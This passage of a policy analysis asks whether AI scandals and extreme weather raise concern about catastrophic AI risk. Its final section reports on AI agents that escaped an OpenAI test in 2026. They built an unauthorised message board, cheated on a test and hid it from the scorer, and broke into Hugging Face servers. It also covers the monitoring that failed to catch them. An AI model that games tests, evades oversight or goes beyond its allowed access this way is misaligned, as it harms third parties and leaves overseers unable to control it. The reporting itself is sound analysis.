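AI does badly on several of the conditions. The researchers saw no AI body with both technical expertise and the standing to bring rival powers together. Attribution would also be difficult. Investigators could trace Chernobyl's fallout to a single reactor, but if an AI system shut down a power grid, the fault might lie with the model, the company that deployed it or an attacker who misused it.

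The ozone case also had a commercial solution that AI lacks. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and sell substitutes to the same customers. A company whose business is building ever more capable AI has no obvious substitute to sell if governments forbid it to do so.

### Does extreme weather make people worry about the climate?

In all these cases, the response addressed the same kind of danger as the event. Spillover requires a present harm to make people concerned about a much larger one. Climate change is the closest parallel that researchers have studied in depth. A flood or heatwave is concrete and local, while long-run climate change is a larger danger that many people find distant.

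Studies that used weather records to test whether unusual weather changes people's views on climate change had mixed results, and the few that followed opinion over time generally found little or no effect. A 2019 review covered 32 papers that instead asked people about their own experience of unusual weather. In 27 of them, people who reported such experience were more convinced of climate change or more worried about it. But someone who already worries about the climate is also more likely to remember a hot summer as unusual, which could explain part of the link.

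A later meta-analysis of data on 351,378 people found an average correlation of 0.098 between experience and views on climate change. Experience would then account for about 1% of the variation in those views (0.098² ≈ 0.01). Another meta-analysis estimated that an extra degree Celsius of local temperature raises worry by 1.2%.

Stronger studies follow the same people over time or use the chance timing of survey responses. *More talk, no action?* matched 35,678 people in a long-running British survey to maps of floods and records of heatwaves. *Come Rain or Shine* (Sansone, 2026) used the same survey with a different measure of heat, so the two sets of results aren't independent. *Experiencing climate change* (Gärtner and Schoen, 2021) followed up to 18,010 German voters from 2016 to 2019.

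Two other teams studied Americans. Arias and Blair (2024) were already surveying people in four southern states for *In the Eye of the Storm* when Hurricane Ian struck in September 2022, killing 155 people. *Experience, Narratives, and Climate Change Beliefs* (Djourelova, Durante and colleagues, 2024) compared people who answered a national survey in the four weeks before a local disaster with people who answered in the four weeks after.

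| Study | Event | Change in opinion | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *More talk, no action?* | Flood within 1 km in the past two years | 3.6 points more likely to believe climate change will affect the UK within 30 years | Not tested separately |
| *More talk, no action?* | Heatwave in the past month | 2.8 points more likely to believe the same | Undetectable at four months |
| Sansone | Extreme heat | Concern up by about 3% | Two to three months |
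| Arias and Blair | Hurricane Ian, per standard deviation of exposure | 7.3 points more likely to call climate change a top priority | At least one month, gone by six |
| Gärtner and Schoen | Unusual or extreme local weather | No sustained change | Not applicable |
| Djourelova and colleagues | Local disaster | Concern up 1.4 to 2.6 points among liberals, down 2.5 to 2.6 among conservatives | Several weeks |

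Extreme weather therefore does raise concern about climate change, but the effect is usually small and fades. Konisky, Hughes and Kaylor, in *Extreme weather events and climate change concern*, also found a modest rise in concern, and only after recent events. The German result may be even less favourable than it looks, because Gärtner and Schoen show that a common statistical method makes estimates in this field seem far more certain than they are. That method could also partly explain some of the positive findings elsewhere.

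The effect is also very local. In Britain, a flood within 1 km changed people's beliefs, but the effect of floods within 5 km was so small that it could have been due to chance. Few people live within 1 km of a flood. *More talk, no action?* estimates that doubling the number of floods would raise belief in climate change across the whole population by only 0.26 points.

The hurricane result is the most relevant to salience because it concerns people's priorities. Seven points is a large change for a single event, though Ian was the third costliest disaster in American history. As a check, Arias and Blair also measured support for a stronger military, which did not change, so people weren't just agreeing more with everything.

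### From concern to action

People who came to believe more strongly in climate change didn't live differently. In the British survey, floods and heatwaves had no detectable effect on how often people saved energy, avoided packaging or drove. One person's efforts make almost no difference to the climate, so even people with strong beliefs may sensibly keep their habits. Voting for a policy is a better test of belief, since a law binds everyone.

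About five weeks after Hurricane Ian, Floridians voted on a tax break for homeowners who protected their houses against flooding. Support was 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of exposure to the storm. The measure won 57.3% of the vote but failed because it needed 60%. The effect of exposure was small, and the measure addressed only flood damage, which voters had just suffered, and would not have slowed climate change.

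The effects of repeated events did not accumulate either. Sansone followed people for about six years, during which belief in climate change and concern about it generally rose. Both rose about 2 points less on a 100-point scale among people who lived through the most unusual heat than among comparable people who did not. The gap was widest among homeowners and people who were more concerned to begin with. Sansone suggests that people with the most to lose play down the risk to protect themselves from anxiety. The hurricane data provide less firm evidence of the same pattern. Ian's effects lasted longer among people who escaped a second, weaker hurricane six weeks later than among people who went through both.

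These results count against the hope that a series of AI incidents would steadily build concern. They don't rule out concern growing for other reasons, since concern about the climate rose in Britain over those years.

### The same storm, opposite conclusions

People with different views should usually move closer together when they see the same evidence. This happened in Britain, where strong supporters of right-wing parties were initially less convinced of climate change. Heatwaves raised their belief in it by 10 points and had much less effect on everyone else. Hurricane Ian moved Republicans and Democrats by similar amounts on most questions.

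Djourelova and colleagues found the opposite across a larger set of American disasters. Liberals became more concerned and conservatives less, which widened the gap between them on climate change by 11%. The two changes largely cancelled out, so the average alone would suggest that disasters had no effect. The results for Ian might differ because of its severity, or because the larger set of surveys dates from 2006 to 2013.

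News coverage may explain some of the division. After a disaster, both liberal and conservative outlets ran more stories about the disaster, but only liberal outlets ran more stories about climate change. Conservative outlets were also more likely to deny that the two were connected or to treat the idea with sarcasm. The division appeared only in counties with at least one local newspaper, but these counties may differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

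Djourelova and colleagues also showed 400 people a video of damage from Hurricane Ian and asked what had caused it. Liberals were 21 to 41 percentage points more likely than conservatives to mention climate change, depending on the question. About 70% of participants expected someone from the other side to disagree with them about the cause. This is nearly the reverse of a fire alarm, which lets people expect others to agree about what it means.

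Support for climate policy seems to depend more on whether people blame climate change for extreme weather than on how exposed they are to it. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) analysed surveys of 71,922 people in 68 countries. For five of seven kinds of extreme weather, people in more exposed countries were no more likely to support climate policies, but people who blamed climate change for extreme weather were. This may be partly because people who already favour climate policy are quicker to blame a storm on climate change. The study also had no data on which respondents had experienced extreme weather. But a worldwide survey described in AlphaGalileo's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* fits the same pattern, with fairly low concern in some regions that flood often.

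Explaining how a disaster is connected to its underlying cause can help or backfire. In one experiment, telling people that climate change had made floods worse also changed their beliefs about heatwaves, and telling them the same about heatwaves changed their beliefs about floods. This spillover between two harms with a common cause supports the idea that people can be taught to connect a biased algorithm with other AI failures. But in another experiment, Republicans who read about wildfires were less willing to support a tax to protect against future fires if the text mentioned climate change.

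### How far the parallel with AI reaches

Spillover should be easier for climate change than for AI in one respect. A heatwave shows what a warmer world would be like, and a long run of heatwaves is evidence that the world is warming. A privacy breach is neither an example of an AI takeover nor evidence that one is coming. If heatwaves raise concern about climate change by only a few points, most privacy breaches should raise fear of an AI catastrophe by less.

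In other respects, opinion on climate change is harder to shift than opinion on AI. Most people had firm views on climate change long before these studies began, and about 80% of the British respondents already believed in it, which left little room for change. American politics is also unusually divided on the subject. If opinion on AI divides less along party lines, the British results may be a better guide than the American ones.

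Most of the weather studies also can't detect an effect on a whole country, because they compare people an event affected with people it didn't. In Europe, the share of people who named climate change among the most important issues rose markedly after 2016, and something must have caused that rise, even if it wasn't local weather. A major AI incident would reach nearly everyone at once through the news, so a comparison between neighbouring towns would miss its effect.

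Peisker, Hoffmann and Muttarak (2026), in *Climate news mediates extreme weather effects on climate change concern*, come closest to measuring how much of extreme weather's effect on public concern comes through the news. They combined surveys of more than 600,000 people in 22 European countries with 1.2 million online articles. Unusual warmth raised the share of people who chose climate change as one of the two most important issues facing the European Union. Extra coverage in national outlets accounted for only about 12% to 15% of that rise, and regional coverage had no detectable effect. If the rest came from feeling the heat, people who only read about an AI incident might react weakly. But the study didn't measure television coverage or conversation, which may explain some of the rest.

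Warm weather led to more climate stories when it coincided with a United Nations climate conference, which is consistent with Kingdon's model. An AI incident in the week of an international summit might therefore receive far more attention than the same incident a month later.

Laws are slow to make compared with public concern that lasts a few months. The conventions that followed Chernobyl took five months with an experienced agency in charge, and the Montreal Protocol took two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. If alarm about AI faded as fast as alarm about the weather, officials would have to finish most such agreements after the public had lost interest, unless they had started before the incident.

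## What followed earlier AI scandals and the release of ChatGPT

Extreme weather is only a parallel to AI incidents, but AI and the data systems around it have caused scandals of their own. Governments' responses give some idea of whether concern spread beyond the original harm. The table compares four scandals with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which showed what AI could do but did little direct harm.

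| Event | Harm | Main response | Link to extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS risk scores, 2016 | A program wrongly rated Black defendants as dangerous more often than white ones | Warnings for judges, critical reports, a federal review | Weak |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Misuse of tens of millions of people's data | A privacy law in California | No prominent one |
| Dutch childcare benefits, 2021 | False accusations of fraud against tens of thousands of parents | The government's resignation, compensation, a watchdog for algorithms | No prominent one |
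| Deaths linked to chatbots, from 2024 | Suicides of teenagers and other users | Lawsuits, hearings, rules for companion chatbots | In the press and in campaigns, but not in the main laws |
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | Little | A summit, safety institutes, rules for the most capable models | Explicit |

These are a few famous cases with no comparison group, so they can't show what would have happened without each event. The lack of a documented link is also weak evidence that there was no effect, because a legislator who became uneasy about AI in general after a data scandal would have had no reason to say so in a privacy law.

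### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users and used it to profile voters. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress in April, and the consultancy announced in May that it was closing.

The scandal influenced at least one law. The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *CA AB375* (2018), a consumer privacy law, name Cambridge Analytica and give the affair as a reason people wanted more control over their data. But as in Kingdon's model, a proposal was ready when attention arrived, because campaigners had begun work on a privacy initiative before the story broke. They collected 625,000 signatures, almost twice as many as they needed to put it to a public vote. According to IVN's *California Legislature Passes Most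 Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country* (2018), legislators then passed the law with no votes against it, which spared technology companies a campaign that might have cost them $100 million.

Even on privacy, the result disappointed some campaigners. In IAPP's *California passes landmark privacy legislation*, the privacy advocate Nicole Ozer said concern about privacy was at an all-time high, but that legislators had drafted the law hastily and it failed to give people the protection they wanted.

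The law covers personal information and does not address AI escaping human control. The public mostly saw the affair as a story about Facebook and political consultants, so it probably failed to raise concern about extreme AI risk because people did not attribute it to AI.

### How Americans ranked AI dangers in June 2018

A survey from the following month provides rare evidence of how the public ranked privacy against extreme risk. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. Each person rated five issues chosen at random from a list of 13, which included an accident with AI in the military or in critical infrastructure that could kill at least a tenth of humanity.

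The table gives results for six of the issues. The last column shows how many people saw at least an 80% chance that each issue would affect large numbers of Americans within ten years.

| Issue | Very important to manage | At least 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 64% | 38% |
| Cyberattacks using AI | 62% | 36% |
| Bias in hiring | 57% | 22% |
| AI that acts against its users' values | 56% | 27% |
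| Bias in criminal justice | 56% | 21% |
| AI failures that kill a tenth of humanity | 53% | 22% |

Respondents rated data privacy the most important of the 13 issues and the deadly failures the least important. The 11-point gap is too large to be chance, since nearly 800 people rated each. But more than half of respondents called each issue very important, and ratings varied much more by age than by issue. On average, 85% of people over 73 called an issue very important, compared with 40% of those under 38.

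Zhang and Dafoe think people rated dangers as less important if they considered them unlikely. That would explain why people ranked a disaster killing a tenth of humanity below the safety of self-driving cars. The likelihoods people gave are hard to take literally, because it is difficult to believe that a fifth of Americans were nearly certain such a disaster would happen within ten years.

Respondents also ranked AI among the less likely and less harmful of 15 global risks. Yet the median respondent saw a 54% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person within ten years, and 12% of respondents expected such machines to have an extremely bad effect, possibly human extinction. Many people therefore thought very powerful AI was close but did not treat it as a priority.

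These results are only weak evidence against a large spillover from the privacy scandal, because nobody had asked the same questions before it. Concern about extreme risk might have been even lower in 2017. Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) does report an earlier measure of trust in Facebook. In a pilot survey from July 2017, eight months before the scandal, people already trusted Facebook with AI much less than they trusted other organisations. If researchers had surveyed people only after the scandal, they could easily have attributed this existing distrust to it.

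### Biased scores in courts and benefit offices

COMPAS is a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had given higher-risk scores to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races.

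Both claims can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 out of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 out of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 60% of those it flags in each group reoffend. It therefore wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend (40%), but only 8 of the 80 in the second (10%).

The dispute led to a great deal of research on what fairness means for algorithms, a question about bias rather than other dangers of AI. Courts and legislators didn't clearly turn against the scores. In July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS as long as they received warnings about its limits. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* later described serious flaws in such tools, but by then several jurisdictions had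 made them mandatory.

Officials did sometimes discuss present harms and extreme risk together. In October 2016, five months after ProPublica's story, a White House council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016). The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy" (reproduced in MIRI, *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, 2016). It thought the best way to prepare for them was to address existing problems of security, privacy and safety while funding longer-term research. Officials therefore used the connection between the two kinds of risk as a reason to concentrate on present harms, which is the reverse of the fire-alarm hope. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, still called the outcome very promising because the government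 had at least acknowledged the long-term concerns.

Seven years later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered both kinds of risk. It required the Department of Justice to report on AI in sentencing, parole and bail, and required companies developing the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. This looks more like the cooperation that Stix and Maas proposed than like spillover. People worried about bias and people worried about catastrophe each got something, and there is no sign that the first concern produced the second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

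The Dutch scandal had much larger political consequences. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and demanded large repayments, which pushed many families into debt. One of its tools was an algorithm that scored applications for risk and treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Families received compensation, the data protection authority fined the tax authority, and the Netherlands later set up a watchdog and a public register for government algorithms.

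An incident can therefore bring down a government without prompting discussion of extreme AI risk. A parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, judges and an unforgiving law, and the algorithm was only part of the problem. Its role was large enough to lead to a watchdog for algorithms, but the watchdog's task was to prevent discrimination and arbitrary decisions.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

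Harm from chatbots is easier to attribute to AI because the victims' conversations are on record. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot that played a fictional character. His mother sued the company, and Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. By then, reports of people losing touch with reality after long conversations with AI had risen sharply, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* mentions a lawsuit over a chatbot that answered 1,460 messages from one manic user within 48 hours.

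Some journalists and campaigners linked these cases to extreme risk. In *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety*, Cuthbertson (2025) used the 14-year-old's death to suggest how a far larger disaster might happen by accident. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) wrote that chatbots that seemed to drive users into psychotic episodes had made fears of an AI catastrophe harder to dismiss, and that such products had already, in a sense, "gone rogue".

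If Anyone Builds It's *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025) connects chatbot harms to extreme risk more fully. It argues that chatbots don't seem to be following a plan to make people psychotic, but they keep encouraging delusions even when this will obviously cause lasting harm, so nobody should give power to a system that behaves this way. On this argument, chatbot harms are more relevant to extreme risk than a data leak is, because the systems did something their makers hadn't intended. But the argument comes from people who already feared catastrophe, so it shows that people can make the connection, not that ordinary readers did.

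Legislators mostly addressed chatbot harms and catastrophic risks separately. In autumn 2025, California's governor signed two AI laws about two weeks apart. One requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. The other requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. The second law grew out of a bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, before the first lawsuit over a teenager's death. The deaths therefore can't have started that effort, though they may have made the law easier to pass.

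Federal policy in 2026 was similarly divided. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes a plan by President Trump that gave some attention to child safety, and a separate order in June that required the government to assess powerful new models. National security concerns prompted the order.

### The release of ChatGPT and the policies of 2023

ChatGPT had about 100 million users within two months of its release. People could learn that it was AI and what it could do by trying it themselves rather than relying on journalists, and they knew that many others were trying it too. Wong writes that fears of a machine takeover moved "practically overnight" from films into sober public discussion.

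Governments and experts then did more about extreme risk in one year than they had after any of the four scandals:

- In March 2023, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.
- In May, hundreds of experts and executives signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk.
- In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that warned of potentially catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Britain and the United States also announced institutes to test such models.
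- In December, European negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models as part of the EU AI Act.

The AI Act offers the closest thing to a comparison, within one law, of the effects of the earlier scandals and of ChatGPT. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, already had strict rules for AI used to decide on public benefits or to assess whether someone would reoffend, the uses at issue in the Dutch and COMPAS cases, but it had none for general-purpose models. The final law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its preamble lists problems of human control among them. European governments had begun discussing general-purpose models before ChatGPT came out, so its release probably made the rules stricter and more urgent but wasn't the origin of the idea to regulate these models.

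Cuthbertson quotes a 2021 prediction by Mario Herger, a technology researcher, that AI safety would become a priority only after an AI killed thousands of people or stole hundreds of billions of euros. In 2023, governments began to act without such a disaster. One reason may be that a new capability is more relevant to extreme risk than a biased score is. Arguments for extreme risk depend on AI becoming very powerful, and ChatGPT suggested that this might happen soon. In *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner says people had long expected AGI to be many decades away, but most estimates now range from a few years to 20 years.

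Many politicians had never considered the risk of an AI catastrophe, so ChatGPT could make it salient to them even if its release was weak evidence that catastrophe was likely. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, by contrast, had already studied the subject closely. That may be why they said that even an AI solution to a famous mathematical problem would hardly change their estimates.

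Much of what followed was not binding. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* noted two months after the letter that no company or government had carried out the pause. The Bletchley declaration imposed no duties. Political interest in the risks also declined. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration in favour of safe and inclusive AI that 60 countries supported. Cuthbertson reports criticism that the meeting was more concerned with economic growth than with danger. The European rules survived this shift because they were already law.

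### Was the Statement on AI Risk a fire alarm?

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was a deliberate attempt to sound a fire alarm in the strict sense. In 22 words, its signatories called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. In the introduction, the Center said the statement was partly meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously.

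The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described a problem much like the one in the smoke-filled room. He said in The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* that even people working in AI wrongly believed only a handful of their colleagues were worried, when many expressed concern in private. He called the Statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

A public list of names was well suited to correcting that belief. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Once newspapers around the world had printed the list, a researcher who raised the subject at work could assume that colleagues had seen it.

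Politicians also soon spoke more openly. About a week later, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced what became the Bletchley summit, and in September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the Statement in her annual address. But the Statement was only one of several signals in those months. Hinton had left Google earlier in May to speak freely about the risks (Fortune, 2026). The press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, so the wider public was already worried before the Statement appeared.

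A direct test would have been to ask AI researchers, before and after the Statement, how many of their colleagues they thought were worried, but nobody seems to have done this. Hendrycks's account is plausible, but he organised the Statement and had an interest in its success.

Doubts about the signatories' motives also limited the warning's effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy, and a critic in Popular Science called it "self-serving hype". Executives who call their product dangerous also imply that it is powerful. Readers who suspected a marketing motive would have learned only that the executives claimed to be worried. The suspicion fits Hinton less well, since he gave up his job to speak out.

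The Statement also did not show that experts agreed. Meta's leaders didn't sign it, and prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Meta's Yann LeCun continued to reject the idea that extinction was a pressing risk. So it could not make the danger itself common knowledge, as the EA Forum's definition of a fire alarm requires. It probably did help make concern respectable among experts and politicians, which is the easier condition Grace finds in Yudkowsky's essay.

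The Statement also proposed no specific measures, which made it easy for rivals to sign but gave governments nothing to carry out. The pause letter had made a specific request, but the companies it addressed went on building larger models.

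## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the political response

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. No AI system had broken through its operators' controls in the earlier scandals. The break-in is one of the closest matches so far to the warning shot that people worried about extreme risk had described.

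### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards, but it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May, when agents in training found ways around both restrictions. One agent left a note asking the others for a missing file, and such notes grew into an unauthorised message board. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know its full extent. Staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to delete the messages, and restarted the tests, but the agents had a new board by 8 July.

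The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Stuck agents began to look for answers on outside services, including Hugging Face, where they ran programs on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

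Most of this was pointless even as a way to cheat, because most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed. They wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

The outside organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many tried to hide their cheating from the scoring program, but they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI also found agents that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

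The reviewers took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. But they worked from records OpenAI gave them, and their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour. They did not examine how well the safeguards had worked or how much damage the agents had done.

### Reactions from July to November

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in by AI agents | None |
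| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents were its own | None |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies publish a letter | None |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI | A demand, backed by the threat of legal action |
| 21 August | Alabama issues a subpoena | Compulsory |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill | None unless Congress passes it |
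| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning | None |
| September | Amodei calls for a slowdown | None |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord at the White House | Voluntary |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Depends on the court |
| November | Amodei proposes a law | None unless Congress passes it |

In the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing the most advanced AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which people who would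 all gain from cooperating each have a reason not to.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, but he said in a podcast released the same day that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to adapt (AFP, *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'*, 2026).

The attorneys general were more concerned with OpenAI's conduct than with the pace of AI. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues told the company to keep its records, protect whistleblowers and stop such tests until it could run them responsibly. They cited consumer protection and data privacy laws and did not mention extinction. Alabama's attorney general then announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). According to WSHU's *CT leaders demand answers from OpenAI over rogue AI agents* (2026), Connecticut joined an investigation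 by several states, and members of Congress gave OpenAI until 1 October to hand over documents.

The Sanders bill went much further. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which is loose enough to argue that it covers models already on sale. On the same day, two other members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write guidelines for the safe use of AI agents. Common Dreams notes that companies would be free to ignore them.

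Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in a post that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Khaleej Times, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Coxon also called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot that might make American companies more willing to sign agreements to slow down.

Later in September, Amodei called for a slowdown. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the White House meeting at the end of the month led to an accord signed by President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies. The companies would set up internal controls, bring in an outside auditor and have a committee of each board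 read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

In November, Amodei asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The proposed law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, who advises Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to keep competitors out.

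### What had legal force in early December

By early December, Congress had not passed the Sanders bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act or anything like Amodei's plan. The steps that could compel OpenAI to act all relied on laws passed before the break-in. States had opened investigations, and the newsletter AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, had also opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies and planned to demand documents and testimony.

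California's lawsuit is the most serious of these steps. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its products. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI company had found. No court has tested the allegations.

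The fines could be small for OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, so 80 incidents counted as one violation each would total $400,000. A court might count many more violations, such as one for each customer OpenAI misled. California has also asked for an order to stop the conduct, and that order could affect how OpenAI tests its models.

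The accord has none of this force. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it sets no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the outside auditors or what standards they will apply. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. AI Central adds that the companies already had safety teams and outside evaluations, and that the accord requires less of them than some had publicly asked for.

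OpenAI made some costly changes without waiting for a law. It paused part of its training and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also began requiring automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning in many kinds of training and testing. But the pause did not keep new models off the market for long, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

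### A warning shot, or a badly run test?

Nate Soares, who directs MIRI and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the Associated Press that people should treat the break-in as a warning shot and stop making models smarter. Yoshua Bengio described the break-in as a wake-up call and expected more such attacks if AI development continued on its current course. Both comments appear in a report carried by KSAT, a Texas television station.

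OpenAI also called the break-in a warning shot, "for us and for the world". But Soares wanted countries to agree not to build more capable models, whereas OpenAI wanted to spend more on safeguards and to slow down only when those safeguards fell behind. So even people who agreed that the break-in was a warning disagreed about what to do, which is the difficulty Grace raised in discussing Hiroshima.

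The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conceded that the controls had been weaker than they expected, but they did not regard the break-in as a loss of control. If the term means that people can no longer switch the agents off, there was no loss of control in July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests once it understood what was happening. California seems to use a broader definition that counts any episode in which agents got out of bounds, even briefly, and there were dozens of those in July.

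The definition matters less than whether good safeguards or luck ended the escape, and the evidence on that reflects poorly on OpenAI. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI had tools for monitoring agents' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of those tools would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

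Other commentators saw hype or carelessness. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the disclosure suited OpenAI's need to raise money as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Critics had raised the same suspicion of marketing about the Statement on AI Risk.

The order of events counts against a publicity stunt. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted its part, and OpenAI faced investigations, delays and a lawsuit as a result of the admission. OpenAI may still have chosen its words to impress investors, but the outside review supports the main facts, which are alarming regardless of how the company described them.

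The charge of carelessness is stronger, because OpenAI largely admits it. In later tests, the company found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Someone could conclude that the danger came from the unusual test conditions rather than from the models.

A hundredfold reduction in each agent's chance of breaking out may not be enough when many agents are running at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,200 agents running independently has a 1% chance of breaking out. About 12 would break out. If the chance falls to 0.01%, there is still about an 11% chance that at least one gets out. In July, one escape could quickly lead to many because agents shared what they had found.

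According to California's complaint, an agent escaped again on 20 September, even though OpenAI had strengthened its security. The company detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions similar incidents at other companies, including four cases in which Anthropic's models entered outside systems without permission and a similar disclosure by Meta.

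Another objection is that talk of catastrophe shifts responsibility away from companies. If people describe "rogue" agents as a force of nature, they may forget that OpenAI's staff switched off safeguards and missed the early signs. OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit has a similar effect, because it presents the problem as one the whole industry shares.

Officials mostly resisted this. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed" the model and concentrated on what its staff had failed to do. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said that if the companies found the technology so frightening, they should stop. But the objection points to a trade-off for anyone who hopes concern about such incidents will spread to catastrophic risk. An official who treats the break-in as negligence has a clear culprit and existing laws to apply, and does not need to think about extinction.

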